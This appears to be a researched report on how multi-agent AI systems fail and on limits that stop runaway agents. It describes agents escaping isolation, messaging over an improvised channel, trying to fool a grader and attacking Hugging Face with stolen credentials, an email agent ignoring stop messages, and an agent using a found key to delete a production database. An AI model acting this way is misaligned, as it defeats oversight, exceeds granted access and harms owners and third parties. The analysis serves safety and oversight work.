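Using models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

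That correlation is hard to interpret because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that, because models tend to fail together on hard questions, whether they agree "too much" depends on what a researcher assumes independent models would do.

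Messages between agents can correlate their errors, even if those errors were independent at first. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of a team's first agent and tracked how many others adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error spread one step at a time. When an agent hears from several others, repeated exposure makes it more likely to adopt the error. If each message independently had a 20% chance of convincing an agent, ten messages would convince it 89% of the time.

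### What "error amplification" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that ranged from financial analysis to software repair. All the designs had the same tools and total computing budget.

In the independent design, several agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralized design, the agents debated each other. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. The third column below is calculated from the average success rates in the second.

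| Design | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17 in the last column is Kim and colleagues' trace-level measure of error amplification. It estimates, from records of the runs, how much extra work comes from coordination failures between agents, not how much more often independent teams fail than a single agent. Their task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3.

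Even on that definition, 17.2 is puzzling. Independent agents don't coordinate, and the study's breakdown of errors shows no coordination failures among them. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures, such as efficiency, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on performance.

Simple probability also limits how much worse a team can do. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a team of n agents that each handle one subtask, where any uncaught error ruins the result. Such a team is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. A team of four agents, each with a 5% error rate, would fail 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often as one agent. The paper cites 17.2 alongside this limit, but 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the teams in Kim's main comparison had no more than four agents.

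In that four-agent example, correlation would help, because if all four agents always failed together, the job would fail only 5% of the time. Correlation makes things worse when harm grows with the number of errors, or when the agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes.

### When agents can check one another

Checking works well when agents make errors independently. A checker that caught three-quarters of the errors in the four-agent example would cut the team's failure rate from 18.5% to 4.9%, about the same as for one agent. Similarly, if three agents each answer a question wrongly 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and costs three times as much to run as one agent.

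Kim and colleagues found that checking helped in practice too. Designs that included it reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where figures are relatively easy to verify. Centralized teams succeeded on 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. Some of that gain probably came from agents researching different parts of a question in parallel.

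The same design cut success from 56.8% to 28.2% on a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depended on the last. The agents had little work to divide, so they used much of their budget on messages. Across all the benchmarks, centralized teams took almost four times as many turns as a single agent.

A checker is most useful when it has evidence that the worker didn't use. Running the tests or opening the original document can expose a mistake that a second copy of the model would repeat if it read only the worker's summary. It also helps if the checker reaches its own answer before seeing the worker's. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected very little, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to larger models writing more persuasive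 justifications, which lead other agents to defer to them.

Mixing models can also lower performance. In a small test of 13 mixed teams, Kim and colleagues found that the centralized ones scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the strong model. A weaker model may check work poorly even if its mistakes differ from the worker's.

### How the attack on Hugging Face spread

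The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved both a shared error and a rapid spread of harmful behavior. The two main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the nonprofit evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

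Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a shared internal service. Other agents came across it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. Submitting those answers would have earned a perfect score. But the instructions said that only the intended method counted, and the agents inferred from the ExploitGym paper that an automated grader would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained any other way. OpenAI's setup included no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the one they expected. Their search for clues about how it worked led to the attack on Hugging Face.

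The agents' errors were correlated because they shared a model, instructions, a paper and messages that repeated the same claim. Agents did correct some other mistakes on the board. When one agent confidently predicted the next wave of computer restarts, others soon reported that it was wrong, because they could see when restarts happened. The belief about grading was much harder to test because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report its grade.

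The attack spread within hours. At about 04:40 UTC on July 11, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it to the board, and by 06:00 the number of agents taking part was rising quickly. Hundreds more switched to the attack around noon. At about 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and found that the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Around 700 agents joined in total. Activity dropped sharply after about 01:30 on July 12, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once. The investigators don't know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

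The judgment of individual agents did little to slow the spread. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few raised ethical concerns. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and another that avoided disrupting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. Agents could also veto each other's plans, but this didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

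A few agents strongly influenced the rest. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that traced back to it. A misjudgment by an agent in that position could misdirect many others, even if each followed its assignment competently.

The investigation had its own problem with correlated errors. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers checked what they could by hand. Their counts of messages and agents are more reliable than their classifications of why agents acted.

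### Training for persistence and collaboration

OpenAI said it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Both traits are useful on long projects. On ExploitGym, however, the model faced many tasks that may have had no solution.

OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. That is more than the 22% OpenAI reports as unsolved, so if the estimate is right, models must have solved some of the tasks in other ways.

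Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to join the board. These agents rarely gave up, and as they ran out of legitimate ideas they turned to methods outside the rules. An agent that gave up early would have failed its task but done no further harm.

OpenAI trains its models to message other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the research model generalized from that tool to improvised channels. An agent in a training run had already done this on May 12, when it left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

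Training also rewarded some rule-breaking directly. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. The rate of such behavior rose over the training run. Because every copy of a model comes from the same training, all copies share behavior learned this way.

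This explanation is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's review of its own records after the event, and the outside investigators did not examine training. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this explanation by training a similar model without the emphasis on persistence or collaboration and giving it the same tasks. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents attacked outside infrastructure less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and scaffold of its commercial coding product, so the model's training can't have been the whole cause.

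### Drift or competent pursuit

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the idea of a rogue AI from the start, arguing in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that these systems were built to break into servers and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly argues in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that talk of machine intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering and makes its models look powerful.

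In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport argues that running an agent loop for thousands of steps is like a game of telephone, and will almost certainly end in a garbled version of the original goal.

That post first described the "swarm" as ordinary delegation to sub-agents. Readers pointed out that the agents had been working on separate tasks and had found each other. On September 1, Newport added a correction saying OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, with little or no delegation among them.

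The correction did not change the telephone argument, which some readers also disputed. One replied that the agents had chosen a few technical goals and pursued them intelligently and persistently. Another said the cooperation was unsurprising because OpenAI had trained the model to cooperate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* disagrees with those who play the event down, arguing that misalignment looks like an AI doing what it was told in a way nobody intended.

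The agents' aims converged, whereas simple drift should have scattered them. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, and the analysis classed 97 as aiming to get information about the grader or access to it. Newport objects that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its output, which is a fair criticism of that figure. But the agents' actions also suggest shared aims. They reproduced each other's methods, divided up the work and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers.

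The telephone comparison fits some of what happened, because agents often joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help. Some thought that Hugging Face might host the programs they were supposed to break into, and the investigators couldn't find out why they thought so. The engineering criticism is also valid no matter how capable the agents were, because OpenAI had given them impossible tasks and a shared service that let them reach each other.

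The attack was a runaway in the sense that the agents had left their assigned task and kept acting. They kept learning things and changing their plans, so they weren't stuck in a loop, and OpenAI's researchers had launched them, so the attack didn't grow by delegation. Each agent's limited budget ended its run but not the project they shared. When the agent that started the board was running low, it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent went on to assign work to many others.

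## Harmful actions repeated faster than people can stop them

Hugging Face took about two days to lock out the agents attacking it. An agent that can delete files, send payments or buy servers may do most of its damage in the first few minutes, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how fast people react.

### Rate and reaction time

Suppose an agent is clearing out old files, misreads a date format and starts deleting current ones. A rough estimate of the damage is

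```
harmful actions = rate per agent × number of agents
                  × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)
```

If an agent deletes five files a second, and its owner takes two minutes to notice, 30 seconds to decide what to do and 30 seconds to stop it, the agent will have deleted 900 files. Ten agents making the same mistake would delete 9,000 in that time.

This assumes that one switch stops every agent at once. If the owner has to stop them one by one, taking 30 seconds for each, ten agents delete 15,750 files. A hundred agents delete 832,500, because the last one keeps running for more than 50 minutes.

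The amount of harm is also limited by how much there is to damage. If an agent deletes all 600 files in a folder in two minutes, and the owner notices only then, a quick decision and a quick stop won't save any files.

A mistake that affects only some actions can do more harm than one that affects them all, because people take longer to notice it. If 1% of the deletions are wrong, the agent destroys nine good files in three minutes. Nine wrong deletions among 900 are easy to overlook, and if nobody notices for a day, the agent destroys 4,320 good files.

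### What each repetition costs

The formula counts actions, and the same number of actions can cause very different losses.

| Action, performed 900 times | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the same file | One file lost |
| Delete a different file each time | 900 files lost |
| Archive a different email each time | Nothing lost, 900 emails to move back |
| Pay the same $40 refund | $35,960 overpaid |
| Cut the same $100 price by 1% | Price falls to about one cent |

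Deleting a file is idempotent, meaning that repeating it leaves the same state as doing it once, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice. Payment services often prevent this by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. This works well when a network library resends a request, but it may not help when a model asks for the refund again, because the scaffold may treat the new tool call as a new payment and attach a new key.

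Reversible actions can still take a long time to undo. If moving an email back by hand takes two minutes, moving 900 back takes 30 hours, though a script could do it in seconds if a log shows which emails the agent moved. Some actions are reversible only for a while. If an agent mistakenly sets a price to one cent, the shop can easily correct it until customers start ordering at that price.

An action's effect can also depend on the actions before it. Each price cut applies to the already reduced price, so the first takes off a dollar and the 900th only about a hundredth of a cent. The first of 900 database deletions may destroy everything, in which case the other 899 do no further damage.

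### An agent that kept deleting emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed a problem with an OpenClaw email agent early but couldn't stop it in time. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so Yue connected it to the real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete (TechBriefly, 2026). The instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to".

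The real inbox was so big that the scaffold compacted the context. According to Yue, whom Willison quotes, the instruction to wait was lost in the compaction. The agent apparently still had a cleanup job in its context.

Yue's screenshot of the chat shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. to describe what it was doing, and wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01. Yue sent two more messages, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent ran commands to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, with a note to keep looping until the old mail was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly.

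So Yue reacted within minutes at most, but stopping the agent took at least three more. If all the deletions happened in those three minutes, the agent averaged a little over one per second. That is faster than most models can make separate tool calls, but one shell command can delete a batch of emails, so the model's speed doesn't limit the rate of harm.

The screenshot doesn't show why the messages failed. The scaffold may have held them until the current turn ended, so the model never received them, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Either way, a message asking an agent to stop only adds text to its context, while killing the process ends the loop regardless of what the model outputs.

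Afterward, the agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise does little to prevent a repeat, because it can affect a later run only if the scaffold saves it and the model reads it. The instruction to wait, which the agent had not followed, was the same kind of text.

Yue's posts are first-hand, and the screenshot supports the sequence of events, but the cause is less certain. CoClaw, a site about OpenClaw, points out that the public evidence doesn't independently confirm that compaction removed the instruction. The AI Incident Database is more cautious still, saying only in the title of *Incident 1542* that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks, so Yue may have been able to recover most of them.

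### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

Yue was watching the chat, but apparently nobody was closely watching an agent that was correcting errors in the accounts at a global financial-services company. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

In Churchill's retelling, the agent came across a corrupted null value, in a field that should have been either empty or filled in. It called a formatting tool to fix the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying other corrections and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions.

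Those figures imply at least four calls a second, which is too fast for an ordinary agent loop that makes one call at a time, because each call would have to finish in under a quarter of a second. If a call took ten seconds, about 42 must have been running at any moment. Churchill describes a "recursive" loop, which might mean the agent started sub-agents, but a script that sent many requests at once would fit the figures equally well.

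The average price per call, about $3.30, is also odd. It would buy roughly 670,000 input tokens at an illustrative $5 per million, so either the contexts were enormous or many of the calls went to a costly service other than a language model.

If the loop spent money at a steady rate, it cost more than $800 a minute. Stopping it after ten minutes would have saved at least $40,000 of the $50,000, but a daily spending report would have come too late to save any of it.

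Engineers routinely test software by feeding it broken records and making its tools fail, and such a test might well have set off this loop. Churchill goes too far in arguing that, because nobody attacked the agent, no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem. Churchill is right that write access made things worse. An agent that could only propose corrections would still have wasted money, but it couldn't have disrupted transactions by changing the records itself.

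Mandiant's report is the only original source for this case. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) relies on that report, so the news coverage doesn't independently confirm the case. The company is unnamed, and nobody has published its logs or explained how it finally noticed. Mandiant says the report draws on its own field work, which makes it a better source than most vendor anecdotes, though Mandiant's owner, Google, sells protection against this sort of failure.

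### Losses that grow while nobody looks

A slow loss can end up larger than a fast one. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed deployment of Claude for menial coding tasks, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Amazon lost about $500 an hour, a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, but the total was 36 times as high. This may not have been a runaway, since an agent can waste that much by doing simple work on an expensive model.

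A bill from May 2026 shows how a retry can keep adding charges after the agent has moved on. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent was meant to scan DN42, a hobbyist network, and identify the services running on its computers, most of which are small rented servers. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the scan.

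The agent instead planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with backup capacity. It rented five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors, along with load balancers to spread the traffic. It then applied its deployment template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole setup each time. About a day later, the operator found out when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. AWS later agreed to take $1,894.

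*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agent was retrying after deployment errors and that the duplicates made up most of the bill. The claim about the bill is plausible because, at an illustrative $2 an hour each, the original five machines would have cost only $240 a day.

Retries should have been safe, because reapplying an unchanged template to an existing deployment normally changes nothing. But the agent presumably created a new deployment each time, so every retry added machines.

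The cost of such a mistake grows faster than the number of actions, because every machine keeps charging after the agent has created it. Suppose an agent makes a new copy every hour, and each copy costs $10 an hour to run. Twelve hours cost

```
10 × (12 + 11 + ... + 1) = $780
```

and 24 hours cost $3,000, almost four times as much. Turning off the agent at that point prevents new copies, but the 24 existing ones go on costing $240 an hour until someone finds and deletes them.

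The operator was unlikely to notice sooner from the bill. InfoQ reports that AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and AWS's budget alerts rely on that data. The same lag helped attackers who had stolen a small agency's access keys. They ran up $14,000 in one day on an account that normally cost $10 to $15 a month. AWS logs the creation of a machine within minutes, so an alert tied to that log would have cut the time to notice from a day to minutes, provided someone was available to read it.

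Retellings have gotten parts of the DN42 story wrong. Cross names the blogger Lan Tian as the operator, but *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is about someone else's agent. Cross also says the agent "resisted shutdown", but describes strangers on the network trying to confuse or redirect it while the person who could turn it off didn't yet know there was a problem. Some of those strangers may have added to the bill on purpose, since Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and AWS charges for outgoing data.

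### One call that deleted a database

Reacting quickly doesn't help if an agent's first action does all the damage. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single API call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored on the same volume.

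The agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. It searched local files, found an access key with broad permissions and used it to delete the volume. Railway's API didn't require confirmation. This was a runaway only in the sense that the agent had left its assigned task, since it never got stuck in a loop.

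In the model above, there is only one harmful action, however long people take to react. Cutting the time to notice from an hour to a minute would have reduced PocketOS's downtime but not its data loss. People can stop such an action only if the service delays its effect. If a deletion takes an hour to become final, an owner who needs three minutes to react can still cancel it. Particle.news reports that Railway introduced such a delay after the incident.

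PocketOS couldn't reverse the deletion itself, but Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The same article predicted that a full reconstruction would take weeks, but later accounts say only that the company got its data back. Customers still had more than 30 hours of disruption, which left some unable to operate, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

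Crane's account and Railway's response agree on the main facts, but the agent's reasons are much less certain. Crane published a "confession" in which the model listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns readers to treat details from the chatbot with caution. A model asked to explain a disaster will usually produce a fluent explanation, whether or not it matches what led to the tool call. No public reply from Cursor or Anthropic has surfaced.

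### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of this kind involved no AI. It happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what went wrong. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

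Knight's software split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. A feature called Power Peg used a counter to track the shares bought or sold, and stopped sending child orders once they had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg, which, if used again, would keep sending child orders after they had filled the parent.

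In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers for a program starting on August 1. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which continuously sent child orders for each parent order, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached the program sending the orders.

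In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second and almost 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight couldn't simply cancel the trades, because each one involved another party. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so its earlier orders probably made its later ones more expensive.

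Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error, but nobody acted on them in time. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. So staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong, while the system stayed connected to the market.

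Staff made the problem much worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders reaching those servers then started Power Peg there too. The SEC order doesn't include the time of this change. If it came after 30 minutes, and all eight servers then sent bad orders at the rate the first one had, the last 15 minutes would have produced four times as many bad orders as the first 30.

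Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting it before diagnosing the fault would have stopped good orders too, but each minute of lost business would have cost far less than $10 million. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in a settlement with the SEC (2013). It was the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

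### How far the comparison holds for agents

In the Power Peg failure, one part of the system had recorded that the work was complete, but the part doing the work never received that information. Funnel's agent kept repeating its successful query because it lacked similar information.

People who see an agent misbehaving often restart it or restore an earlier version, and either step can make things worse if they haven't found the cause. For example, a restarted agent that sends payments might go back to the top of its list and send them all again.

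An agent that makes one model call every ten seconds, with one action per call, takes 270 actions in 45 minutes. Knight made about 15,000 times as many trades in that time. An owner could catch many of the slower agent's mistakes by hand, but not if it writes a script, deletes in batches or runs alongside thousands of others. The accounting agent's four calls a second already left people very little time.

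Knight's software was also predictable: with the same switch and old code, it would make the same mistake every time, so a single test of Power Peg could have exposed the fault. A language model may handle a broken record sensibly in twenty tests and loop on the twenty-first. Unlike Power Peg, it may also recover on its own, as the agents Ash and Flux did when they ended their relay.

The same flexibility can take an agent into systems its owner never meant it to touch. Power Peg could only send orders through the connections Knight had given it, so disconnecting those servers would have stopped it. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, looked for another credential when it ran into an obstacle. An agent's owners have to know which credentials it could find before they can estimate how much damage it could do in three minutes.

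## Which limits stop a runaway and which do not

People often react too slowly to stop a runaway, so the owner has to set limits in advance. Each limit caps a particular quantity, such as turns, seconds or dollars, and can't stop a runaway that doesn't add to that quantity.

### Turns, retries and seconds

With a turn cap, the scaffold counts the model calls in one agent's loop and ends the run when the count reaches the cap. This stops an agent that keeps repeating a useless query. It doesn't limit what the agent does within a turn, such as running a script that deletes 900 files or starting a sub-agent with its own turn count.

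In Claude Code, a developer can set a turn cap for each kind of sub-agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent that reaches its cap returns its output marked as partial, and the main agent can resume it. This helps when a long job was going well, but the main agent, which is also a model, decides whether to continue. If each resumption reset the cap, a sub-agent capped at 30 turns and resumed nine times could run for 300 turns.

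A retry cap limits the number of attempts at one operation, usually in a network library or a tool's code. Developers often combine it with backoff, which lengthens the wait after each failure. If the wait starts at one second and doubles each time, ten retries take about 17 minutes, long enough for many brief faults to clear. Backoff alone slows a loop but doesn't end it. If the wait stops growing at one minute, the program still retries about 1,440 times a day. The cap ends the retries only in its own layer, so the model can request the same tool again and start a new set.

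A timeout can stop a tool that hangs, which a turn cap misses because the turn never ends. But a timeout on each worker doesn't limit the whole job. In June 2026, Codex had an experimental feature that started one sub-agent for each row of a data file. OpenAI gave each worker 30 minutes by default and allowed six open agent threads at once. A file with 3,000 rows would take 250 hours if every worker ran until it timed out.

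Some time limits can't stop a hang either. Docker's *Budget*, which documents the spending limits in the company's agent software, describes a limit on working time that the program checks only between turns, so the limit won't interrupt a model call or tool that has already started.

### Repetition and lack of progress

A duplicate detector compares each tool call with earlier ones. It could have stopped Funnel's agent after a few of its 254 identical queries. But if an agent searches for "September refunds" and then "refunds in September", an exact comparison treats the second search as new.

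Looser matching catches more loops but also flags more ordinary work. An agent that fixes a bug has to run the same tests after each edit, so the detector should compare results as well as calls. Even then, a timestamp in an error message can make repeats of the same failure look different.

How the scaffold responds to a duplicate tool call matters as much as detecting it. In the shopping-cart case on Google's forum, the tool replied that identical calls weren't allowed, and the model made them anyway. Refusing the duplicate protects the cart, but requests to the model continue to cost money until something ends the run.

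A progress check measures whether the work is advancing. For example, a scaffold could stop a coding agent if the number of failing tests hasn't fallen for 20 turns. This catches an agent that keeps trying different edits without making progress. But it would also stop an agent that needed to read for 25 turns before making one edit that fixed everything, and an agent could pass the check by deleting the tests.

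Many jobs have no such number, so a model has to judge progress. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, says goal mode loops until Codex evaluates that it has met the goal or used up a token budget. If Codex never finds that it has met the goal, only the budget limits the loop.

### Depth and concurrency

A depth cap limits how many levels of sub-agents can exist. Claude Code enforces it by withholding the delegation tool from most sub-agents at the limit, so they have to do the work themselves. Withholding the tool is a much stronger limit than telling an agent not to delegate, although an agent with shell access may still be able to start another copy of the program.

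By default, Claude Code limits sub-agents to three layers below the main conversation. If every agent above the bottom layer starts five others, the limit allows 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. If each starts ten, it allows 1,110.

A concurrency cap limits how many sub-agents run at the same time. Claude Code's default is 20, and Anthropic states that there is no limit on the total per session. If each sub-agent takes five minutes, 20 slots allow 240 sub-agents an hour, or 2,880 in a 12-hour night. At the 3.5 million input tokens per sub-agent in the earlier example, they would use about 10 billion tokens. The cap protects the computer and slows the spending, which gives the owner more time to notice, but it does not stop the cascade.

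Resuming a finished sub-agent takes a slot without checking the cap, and the cap doesn't apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode.

Some concurrency caps cover the whole tree, while others apply to each agent separately. OpenAI's API guide to delegation, *Multi-agent*, describes a cap that counts all descendants of the first agent. OpenClaw lets each agent, including nested orchestrators, have five active children by default. With three levels of sub-agents and no tighter limit elsewhere, 155 sub-agents could be active at once.

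The table gives the defaults in official documentation at different dates in 2026.

| Product | Date | Sub-agents can start others | Running at once | Total over a run |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Codex | June | No | 6 | No limit listed |
| OpenAI API (beta) | July | Yes, to any depth | 3 | No fixed limit |
| Codex | September | No depth setting listed | Codex chooses | No limit listed |
| Claude Code | November | Yes, to three layers | 20 | No limit |

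The September entry for Codex is unclear about nesting. A post on the Chinese developer site CSDN quotes newer Codex instructions telling the model that a spawned agent can start its own sub-agents. If the quotation is accurate, a team that relied on the June default could have lost a limit just by updating Codex.

### One budget for the whole tree

A budget counts tokens or money, so it can limit a single stuck agent, a conversation between agents or a growing tree of sub-agents. But it limits the tree only if all the agents share it. Docker warns that if each of N sub-agents received its own budget, the run could spend N times the intended maximum.

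Suppose an owner allows 500,000 tokens for a job. The main agent starts sub-agents A and B, A starts A1 and A2, and B starts B1 and B2.

| Event | Tokens used | Tokens left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main agent plans the job | 40,000 | 460,000 |
| A and B each use 60,000 | 120,000 | 340,000 |
| A1, A2 and B1 each finish with 50,000 | 150,000 | 190,000 |
| B2 gets stuck and keeps running | 190,000 | 0 |

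The shared budget stops B2, but it also stops A, B and the main agent before they can combine the finished work. If each agent had a separate 500,000-token budget, the others could finish. But B2 could use 500,000 tokens on its own, and seven stuck agents could use 3.5 million.

Combining the two kinds of limit works better. If B2 may use at most 80,000 of the shared 500,000 tokens, it stops with 110,000 left for the other agents. For this to work, the scaffold has to end only B2 and let the rest of the run continue. Docker's software lets an agent draw on a small named budget as well as the overall one, but the whole run stops when any budget runs out, so the final report would still be lost.

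In June 2026, Codex gained an optional token budget shared by all the agents in a run. *Add rollout token budget configuration* (rka-oai, 2026) defined the settings, and *Abort turns when rollout budgets expire*, a second change by the same developer, made each agent stop once the budget was used up. An agent can finish its current response and stops when the program next records its token use, so the run can exceed the limit.

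Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, estimates that ten agents with 2,000-token responses could overshoot the budget by 20,000 tokens. That may be far too low, because the budget also counts input. If each agent's last call had 100,000 input tokens, all counted in full, the overshoot would be 1.02 million tokens.

Owners can give input tokens a lower weight than output tokens. Vaughan reports a default input weight of 0.1, but the original code change sets the default to 1 and uses 0.1 only in an example. At a weight of 0.1, the overshoot would be 120,000. An owner who mistook the default could be wrong by a factor of ten about how much input the budget allows.

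Several agents can also exceed a shared budget because of timing. Suppose 10,000 tokens are left and two agents each need 8,000. Both check the balance before either has spent anything, so together they use 16,000. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of budget overruns in agent software, classifies 11 of its 110 entries as cases where delegation or simultaneous calls caused a sensible check to fail. Another 12 involve frameworks that lack a dependable budget for the whole run. In the paper's test of ordinary counters, all 30 concurrent runs overspent, according to a summary by Vaughan (2026).

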